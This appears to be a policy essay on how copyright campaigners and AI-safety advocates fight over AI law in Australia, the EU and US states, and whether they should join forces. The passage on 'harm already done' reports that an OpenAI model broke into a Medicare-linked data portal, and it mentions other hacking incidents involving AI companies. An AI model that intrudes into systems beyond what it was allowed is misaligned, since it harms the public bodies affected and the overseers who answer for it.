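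Extended collective licensing has divided the creative side. Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, told the government that it supported the scheme because smaller copyright holders would get better access to licensing income. Screenrights also had its own interest in the scheme, since collecting societies would run it. APRA AMCOS wants to negotiate prices itself, and its chief executive, Dean Ormston, accused AI companies of pressing governments, "one country at a time", to abolish the duty to pay. He was answering an OpenAI vice-president, Ann O'Leary, who had reportedly said the company was not ready to discuss training in Australia until the copyright problem was resolved.

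Anthropic signed its first Australian data-centre deal. Williams reported that the company was expected to run its models there, but not train them unless the law changed. So copyright law did not prevent that investment, although it may be preventing AI training there.

APRA launched "Not AI's to Take" in November, with support from the Australian Society of Authors, ARIA and the Guardian, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). The campaign asks Parliament to keep existing protections before making any changes, and has collected 13,530 signatures. Visitors to its website can look up their MP, send a letter and answer a poll on whether AI companies should have to negotiate and pay. The poll has 1,393 responses, but it is weak evidence of opinion beyond the campaign's own visitors. The website also quotes musicians, including Peter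 Garrett, the Midnight Oil singer and a former Labor arts minister, who called the plan "theft, plain and simple". Abroad, the Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* asked writers to sign a statement of opposition.

Rod Sims, who used to run Australia's competition regulator, also supported the campaign. He had helped write the rules that pushed Google and Facebook to pay news publishers. He warned that the proposals could make Australia a copyright "tax haven" for AI companies.

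A parliamentary committee then backed payment. Its final report of 24 November asked the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that refuse. Bansal (2026) pointed out in *AI is learning from creators' work* that a payment scheme assumes training can go ahead once the company has paid. Four days before the report, the law firm Shine Lawyers had started investigating a class action that would argue the opposite, that companies needed consent first. Bansal expects draft legislation in early 2027, so the coalition that won in October 2025 is defending the same law again about a year later.

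### Digital replica laws that passed

Creative groups have also won new laws, mostly ones that require little of AI developers. Tennessee's legislature passed the ELVIS Act unanimously in 2024, with support from the record industry and the Human Artistry Campaign. The act gives people a right over their voice and lets them sue anyone who distributes a tool made mainly to imitate a particular person without permission. Record labels can sue on behalf of their signed artists. Legislators made exceptions for news, satire and films that portray real people, which made a conflict with free-speech law less likely. The act does not ban training AI on recordings. Such a ban would have cost AI companies far more.

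SAG-AFTRA supported the two replica bills that California's governor signed in September 2024. The contract bill gave performers without a union or lawyer some of the protection that actors had won by striking, so studios had already accepted much of it. The bill on dead performers sets minimum damages of $10,000 and exempts documentaries, biographical films, satire and news. Both bills are useful, but neither gives anyone a say over AI training.

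### The EU's copyright duties

The EU went further and put duties on AI developers themselves. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content. Rightsholders had lobbied for this, and in 2023 the European Parliament added a duty to disclose the use of copyright works in particular. The final act requires only a summary of training content in general. The official template for that summary lists major datasets and the most heavily scraped websites but not individual works, so a novelist can rarely use it to find out whether a particular book was included.

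The EU's code of practice explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. In March 2025 publishers, film producers, record companies and journalists attacked its third draft (Meyer, 2025, *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*). The draft treated robots.txt as the only opt-out that companies must always respect, and asked them to make only "reasonable efforts" to avoid piracy sites. It had also dropped a requirement to be open about how they handled opt-outs. The groups said that having no code would be better. Days earlier, former negotiators of the AI Act had complained that the same draft weakened the tests for systemic risks, the EU's equivalent of frontier risks. The Commission called the draft a compromise.

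The final code, published that July, also asked companies to respect other widely used machine-readable opt-outs, but rightsholders' groups still considered the package too weak. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and refused the copyright chapter, so AI companies do not always find frontier rules harder to accept than copyright rules.

### Frontier AI laws in three American states

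After vetoing SB 1047, Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier AI, and Scott Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, partly on their report. The bill's sponsors included Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

By then, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act with support from AI safety groups. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to be more like California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

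| Law | What large developers must do | What its supporters gave up |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days; the law also protects some whistleblowers | SB 1047's duty to hold back dangerous models; outside audits, which an earlier draft required from 2030 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk; first fines of up to $10 million, cut to $1 million |
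| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | An early start for the audits, which begin in 2028 |

The cuts greatly weakened the California and New York laws. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a tenth or less of SB 1047's maximum for a first violation that caused harm. Neither law gives a regulator the power to stop a release, which many safety advocates consider the most important power.

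Safety advocates have nonetheless benefited from trying again. California dropped audit requirements in 2025, and Illinois adopted them a year later. Now that the state laws exist, their supporters also benefit from inaction, because opponents must get a pre-emption bill through Congress to remove them.

### What has stalled in Congress

Most federal bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes, a House majority and the president's signature. The creative industries have struggled to meet these requirements with the NO FAKES Act, which senators published as a draft in 2023, introduced in 2024 and reintroduced in 2025. The sponsors gave websites legal protection if they promptly remove a digital replica after a complaint, and YouTube and OpenAI came to support the bill. Even with studios, labels, actors and some technology companies in favour, it is still stuck in both houses over free speech.

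Proposals on frontier AI risk are further from becoming law. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

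Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something stronger the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. Trump's adviser David Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture", which suggests the president's signature would be hard to get. Anthropic can draft a bill and pay lobbyists to promote it, but the bill would still have to pass every stage to become law.

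### Property, victims, China and harm already done

Copyright is a property right protected by both national law and treaties. News Media Alliance and its co-signatories told Albanese that his government's options would break several treaties, including the Berne Convention, the main international agreement on copyright. The convention allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Whether training exceptions fail that test is unsettled, and Japan and the EU have kept theirs. Still, a minister who wants to weaken copyright has to worry about treaty partners, whereas no comparable agreement requires ministers to regulate frontier AI.

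Campaigns over property also have identifiable victims, which extinction campaigns lack. A singer can play legislators a clone of her own voice, and her complaint leads naturally to a remedy, the right to refuse cloning.

Competition with China counts against both the copyright and AI safety campaigns, but not equally. According to Meyer, OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that American companies would be at a disadvantage if they had to respect copyright and Chinese companies did not. Britain and Australia could dismiss this argument because neither has a frontier developer comparable to OpenAI or its Chinese rivals. The United States does, and an American limit on training could give the lead to Chinese developers who might be less careful. This is a serious objection to the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker one to testing and incident reporting, which need not slow a company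 by much. China has itself required security assessments for many public generative AI services since 2023.

Harm that has already happened may matter most. In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the public learned of it only in September. In October the committee that later backed payment for creators wrote to Albanese asking for independent experts inside the leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia. OpenAI apologised and said it would support mandatory reporting.

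On 10 November Albanese announced a frontier AI law and a regulator to enforce it. Companies would have to accept independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and quickly report incidents to the government, or face significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). He also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* described the plan as the government's response to the Medicare incident. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) connected it with wider unease about a string of hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic.

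Australia promised a law about two months after learning of the breach, while Britain's Labour government has been considering an AI bill since 2024. The Australian government was itself the victim, which no doubt helped. It still has to introduce a bill and get it through Parliament, and by then ministers may also be trying to pass their copyright changes, which the creative groups will try to block.

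## Arguments for and against a joint coalition

Safety advocates who want Australia's frontier AI law may have to decide whether to help creators fight the government's copyright changes. People worried about AI risk have argued over such alliances since late 2022, when digital artists protested against AI images on the portfolio site ArtStation. Some of the early predictions can now be checked.

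### Lawsuits as a brake on AI

In September 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, wrote a plan for helping creators enforce existing laws. Safety groups were hoping for new laws within a year or two. Artists and authors had six class actions under way in the United States but little money to pursue them. Ellen thought companies scraping the web were also breaking laws on personal data and images of child abuse. He wanted safety donors to pay for lawsuits, starting in the EU, where he considered the copyright case stronger.

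Ellen's best argument was that companies have fewer ways to respond to a lawsuit than to a bill. They can lobby to weaken a bill on AI risk, and once it passes they can help decide how officials measure the risk. When somebody sues them, they can only try not to lose. His model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that sued one coal plant after another over any violation it could find. A supporter of his plan added that a climate group would be foolish to turn away neighbours who oppose a coal plant because it spoils their view.

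Ellen was right that lawsuits would be available. Rightsholders have filed more than 130 against AI companies in the United States, and the music society GEMA won a ruling against OpenAI in Munich. There is much less evidence that the cases have slowed AI down. The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion to authors and publishers. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, so the settlement was less than 2 per cent of that. The company also remains free to train on books it buys.

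The comparison with coal is even weaker across borders. A power station has to be fairly near its customers, but a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Anthropic was expected to run its models in Australia and train them elsewhere, which would not make them any safer for Australians.

Ellen has since become more hostile to AI companies. In 2025 he argued that Anthropic's early researchers, whom many safety advocates had seen as allies, had in effect acted as "moderate accelerationists".

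### Barnett's objection to restricting data

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, argued against siding with the artists in December 2022. He had some sympathy for slowing AI down, but thought restricting training data was a bad way to do it. Developers need computing power, data and better algorithms, and if a law restricts only one, they can still make progress with the others. A data rule designed to protect artists' incomes would improve safety only by coincidence.

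Restricting training data could even do harm. Barnett imagined a law letting companies train only on works whose copyright had expired, and suggested that the resulting model might resemble a person from 95 years ago. Researchers might lack the data they needed to make models behave as intended. He also feared an "overhang", in which developers keep improving everything else and then leap ahead when the restriction ends. A bad rule might also be hard to replace with a better one.

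His extreme example has not come true, partly because most creative groups want companies to buy licences. The overhang is a real problem, but it applies equally to the temporary pause that many safety advocates want. His point about coincidence is his strongest, because a company's licence bill depends on whose work it copies, while the danger of its model depends on abilities such as hacking or automating AI research.

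Barnett allowed one exception, writing that siding with "vaguely friendly groups" would be desperate but sensible if very powerful AI was less than five years away. Those five years end in December 2027. More than 1,100 AI company employees warned in July that companies may be close to automating AI research, and anyone who believes them could use Barnett's exception to reject his conclusion. Barnett has since moved further from the safety camp, and in 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work.

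### How much licences would slow a developer

Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year, and a developer has a fixed budget. A licence bill of 10 per cent of the budget leaves 90 per cent for training, so the developer has to wait about eight weeks for the cost to fall by a tenth. The table applies the same reasoning to two developers, with invented budgets and bills.

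| Licence bill | Delay for a developer with $5 billion | Delay for a developer with $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 5 days | 5 months |
| $500 million | 8 weeks | Cannot afford the bill |
| $1.5 billion | 6 months | Cannot afford the bill |

The richer developer's delays are upper limits, because it would probably raise more money rather than wait. A flat fee would therefore do most to stop the developers least likely to build a dangerous model. A fee set as a share of revenue would spare small firms, but would delay large ones even less if they paid it out of later sales.

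An eight-week delay would be useful if the developer spent it on testing, but copyright law doesn't require that. Dario Amodei wants companies to wait about as long, 60 to 90 days, but that wait would come just before a model helps to build its successor, when many safety researchers expect the danger to rise. A licence bill would apply to any model trained on other people's work, including harmless ones such as jingle generators.

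Licensing could also make creators less willing to support strict frontier-risk policy. A record label that receives a share of an AI company's revenue earns more as the company grows, so a pause on frontier development might cost it money. Safety advocates who helped creators win payment could then lose them as allies.

### Disclosure of training data

The two groups' demands conflict much less over disclosure. Novelists want to know whether a company copied their books. Safety evaluators want to know whether a model was trained on detailed material about dangerous pathogens, or on the questions used to test it, which would make its score meaningless. A company with a proper inventory of its training data could answer both groups.

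Creators and safety advocates would need different parts of a training-data inventory. A novelist needs to search by title, while a safety evaluator cares about categories of material and may also want records of later training, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. That stage shapes much of a model's behavior and may involve few copyrighted works. Safety advocates would also not want the inventory made public if it showed where to find the most dangerous material.

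One solution is for developers to give a regulator a full inventory of their training data in confidence and offer the public a search tool for copyright works. Companies would still object to the cost and the risk to trade secrets, but they would have to answer both rightsholders and safety advocates. The EU's AI Act already requires training-data summaries for rightsholders and imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models, so one law can cover both demands.

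In return, safety advocates could ask creative groups to accept a narrow copyright exception for safety research. Researchers sometimes need to copy a model's training data to study why it misbehaves, and a strict copyright law could make that unlawful. Accepting the exception would answer Barnett's best practical objection and cost creative groups hardly any licence income.

### Whether one goal can hold a movement together

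Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, the organisation behind the British trial of AI messages, thinks safety advocates can learn from the climate movement. She told Transformer that the movement's mix of mass protests, local campaigns, shareholder pressure and election work succeeds because everyone involved wants to slow and reverse global heating. She wondered whether AI's critics could ever agree on a single goal, and suggested that regular meetings might help them find one.

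*We are fighting a shared battle* offers a possible shared demand, arguing that both the existential and the present harms would end if companies stopped developing AI and people stopped deploying it. That is true, but most creative organisations don't want companies to stop. They want companies to ask permission and pay for the work they use. Licensing novels does nothing to address the risk of extinction, whereas cutting emissions helps with both asthma and rising sea levels.

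Limiting corporate power is a more promising goal. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) urges safety advocates to join the populist left and organised labour. The writer ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, a group that spends money to oppose candidates backed by the AI industry. The writer argues that any law that meaningfully reduces existential risk will also reduce AI companies' profits, so the companies will resist it and safety advocates need allies used to fighting corporations.

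That argument is persuasive about a pause, but less so about incident reporting, which costs large companies little. Many laws that reduce profits would also do nothing for safety. In an earlier edition of her guide to AI politics, Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute listed a data-centre moratorium and a "token tax" on AI use among the populists' main ideas. Neither would require anyone to test a model. themayadecline replies that laws on job losses or school chatbots make society more resilient to catastrophe, which may be true but is hard to show.

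In the talk *Campaigns in Emerging Issues*, Andrew Freedman draws on his experience with cannabis policy to recommend building coalitions of "strange bedfellows". Freedman co-ordinated Colorado's policy on legal marijuana for the state government and later founded Fathom, an AI governance group. In 2012 Colorado voters approved legalisation, which both the conservative former congressman Tom Tancredo and a regional branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, had supported.

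But Tancredo and the NAACP only had to agree that people should vote yes on a text somebody else had written. They could do so for different reasons and without ever meeting. The coalition that defeated the American ban on state AI laws had the same advantage. Freedman's cannabis campaigners needed only to support the same vote, which is much easier to arrange than the common purpose Rogers's climate campaigners share.

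*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes a similar case using data centres, which more than 800 community groups in 49 American states oppose: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." That works as long as the allies' local goal is also useful for AI safety. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer he expected a joint movement to be overwhelmed by people who badly misunderstand the subject. He gave the example of the argument over how much water data centres use.

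PauseAI's American branch sensibly accepts members who worry about AI for any reason, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. An illustrator angry about copyright can join, but has to campaign for a pause. This protects the group's demand, though it probably keeps the group smaller.

### Leicht's warning about a mass movement

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025 by the policy researcher Anton Leicht, makes the most thorough case against building a movement. It starts from the fact that safety experts keep changing their proposals as the technology changes. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, its demand would have been unworkable by 2025, but its members might still have treated a new demand as a betrayal.

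Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing focus because they can count road deaths, but AI safety campaigners can't see whether the chance of extinction has fallen. Leicht expected a movement with no stable demand and no measure of success to drift towards whatever angered its members, such as lost jobs, the environment or big companies in general. Politicians could then satisfy it with rules that did nothing for safety.

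Leicht also thought a movement would waste two advantages that safety advocates already had. The first was that opposition to the ban on state laws looked spontaneous, so senators took it seriously. If safety donors had organised it, the ban's defenders could have dismissed it. The second was safety experts' credibility with officials, who might start to associate the experts with the movement's most extreme members. Militant groups can help moderate ones, but Leicht believed this works only when outsiders can tell them apart, which is difficult if the same donors fund both.

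Rogers gives an example on the other side, Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021. The public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab credits the group with drawing attention to home insulation, and more moderate organisations then won policy changes. Other groups had worked on insulation for years, so officials had respectable organisations to talk to. AI safety also has such groups, though several share funders.

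Leicht did not object to working with artists. He recommended narrow organisations that each represent one constituency, and named "artists and copyright" as one possible subject. His example was Encode, which combined young people's concerns about AI with legislation on sexual images of children. He, Barnett and Ellen disagree less about whether to work with artists than about how closely and visibly safety groups should tie themselves to artists. Ellen wanted safety donors to give creators money without conditions, which is the kind of link Leicht thought opponents would exploit.

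### How the warning has held up

Opponents have made the accusation he predicted. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, social media accounts accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups were spreading the claim, which persuaded several politicians and reached the White House. Johnston is not neutral, since he runs a group that monitors AI companies, but he concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI.

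The critics hardly needed a mass movement to make the charge, however, because they mostly attacked former employees, organisations and public figures. Staying respectable would therefore not have protected safety advocates from it.

Guilt by association has been a problem too. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that the authorities linked to an activist from the group Stop AI. In April 2026 a 20-year-old threw a Molotov cocktail in an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *AI populism's warning shots* noted that the attacker had joined a PauseAI chat server and written about existential risk. PauseAI condemns violence, but anybody can join an online chat, so a larger movement will have more of these cases to explain.

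The evidence on polarisation comes mainly from the midterms. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) distinguishes the safety donors, who supported candidates from both parties, from the AI populists, who attacked politicians they considered too close to the industry. The Democrats supported by the Anthropic-funded Public First network won, including Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047, but most of its Republicans lost. All ten candidates the populists targeted lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so Gage warns against attributing the losses to the money.

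Congress will therefore have more safety-minded Democrats than safety-minded Republicans, whatever the movement does. That makes it harder to keep the issue bipartisan. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US considers bipartisan support essential after watching climate change become a party issue.

Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This looks like the drift Leicht feared, because the most successful popular campaign is about data centres rather than the AI they run. But safety groups did not start that campaign, and it would have existed without them. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, predict that the Democrats will now divide over what to do about AI, because very different kinds of Democrat won, with little consensus among them.

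Leicht's position on slowing AI is more open than his essay might suggest. In ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *How AI becomes a political crisis*, he explains why a pause would not work but a coordinated slowdown might. However, he does not seem to have withdrawn his objection to building a movement. Some safety advocates complain that hardly anybody has tried to build one. According to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, almost no major safety organisation had done any coalition work or activism, and PauseAI was the only exception until recently. That overlooks the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, but it is broadly right that safety groups have organised few people.

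### The statement against Anthropic

The widest coalition so far agreed on criticisms of one company, Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

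More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center; the heads of PauseAI and ControlAI; Mary Rasenberger, who leads the Authors Guild; Ed Newton-Rex; and the novelist Joanne Harris. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

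The wording lets accelerationists and safety researchers both sign, though they would take opposite sides on almost any bill. An accelerationist can read "self-serving regulation" as rules that would shut out Anthropic's rivals. A safety researcher can read it as rules too weak to restrain Anthropic, and the Center's own announcement accuses the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

The signatories ask readers to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power but don't say how. PauseAI wants to stop every frontier developer, Rasenberger's members want permission and payment, and Verdon wants fewer limits on AI. If Congress proposed mandatory testing before release, the coalition would probably split immediately.

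Anthropic's defenders reply that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI anyway, it may be better for a relatively cautious company to be ahead. A company that believes this has little reason to promise to stop alone, and in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its critics answer that every competitor can justify itself the same way. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this as an ongoing dispute among safety advocates, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports an acrimonious split between the company and the movement that helped create it. Hendrycks is not neutral, since he has advised Anthropic's rival xAI.

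The statement did not stop investors from buying the shares the next day. It may also hurt its safety-minded signatories. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First, one of the largest sources of money for candidates who favour AI regulation, and opponents of regulation already dismiss the company's proposals as regulatory capture. Those opponents can now quote safety researchers who agree that its lobbying is self-serving, even when the company is lobbying for a rule those researchers want.

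### Three kinds of alliance

Creative and safety groups can cooperate without going as far as a common movement.

| Arrangement | What each side promises | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual non-opposition | Not to attack the other's proposals | Roughly how the two sides behave in Congress now | Gives little help to either side |
| Single-issue alliance | To work together on one decision | The 2025 campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws | Ends with the decision, and a partner may take a separate deal first |
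| Shared platform | To support one list of demands | The Pro-Human AI Declaration | Vague wording, or having to defend the partner's demands |

A shared platform can gain or lose votes, depending on how politicians react to a package. Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators support mandatory AI testing, that 50 support compulsory licences for training data, and that the two opinions are unrelated. Then 30 support both and 80 support at least one. A joint bill gets 30 votes if legislators reject it for including a measure they don't support, and 80 if they accept it for the one they do. Separate bills would get 60 and 50. A joint bill makes sense only where most legislators don't much mind the half they don't support. The fight over Baroness Kidron's amendments suggests that British ministers strongly object to the copyright half.

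Single-issue alliances avoid this problem because the partners need to agree on only one vote. They suit decisions such as a new US pre-emption bill, which could override state laws that each group supports, and perhaps a disclosure rule. Neither side would have to defend the other's views on extinction or royalties. Such an alliance also gives Leicht's critics of paid movements less to attack, if each partner pays for its own work.

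Mutual non-opposition requires little of either side until a government offers one of them a deal that harms the other. Australian ministers could offer AI companies easier copyright terms in return for accepting frontier safety duties, much as the White House offered performers' groups a federal replica law in return for blocking state AI rules. Safety groups that had promised only to keep quiet about copyright could accept such a deal without breaking their promise. Creators would be better protected if safety groups also promised to refuse it, but safety groups that kept that promise might lose the law they have wanted for years.
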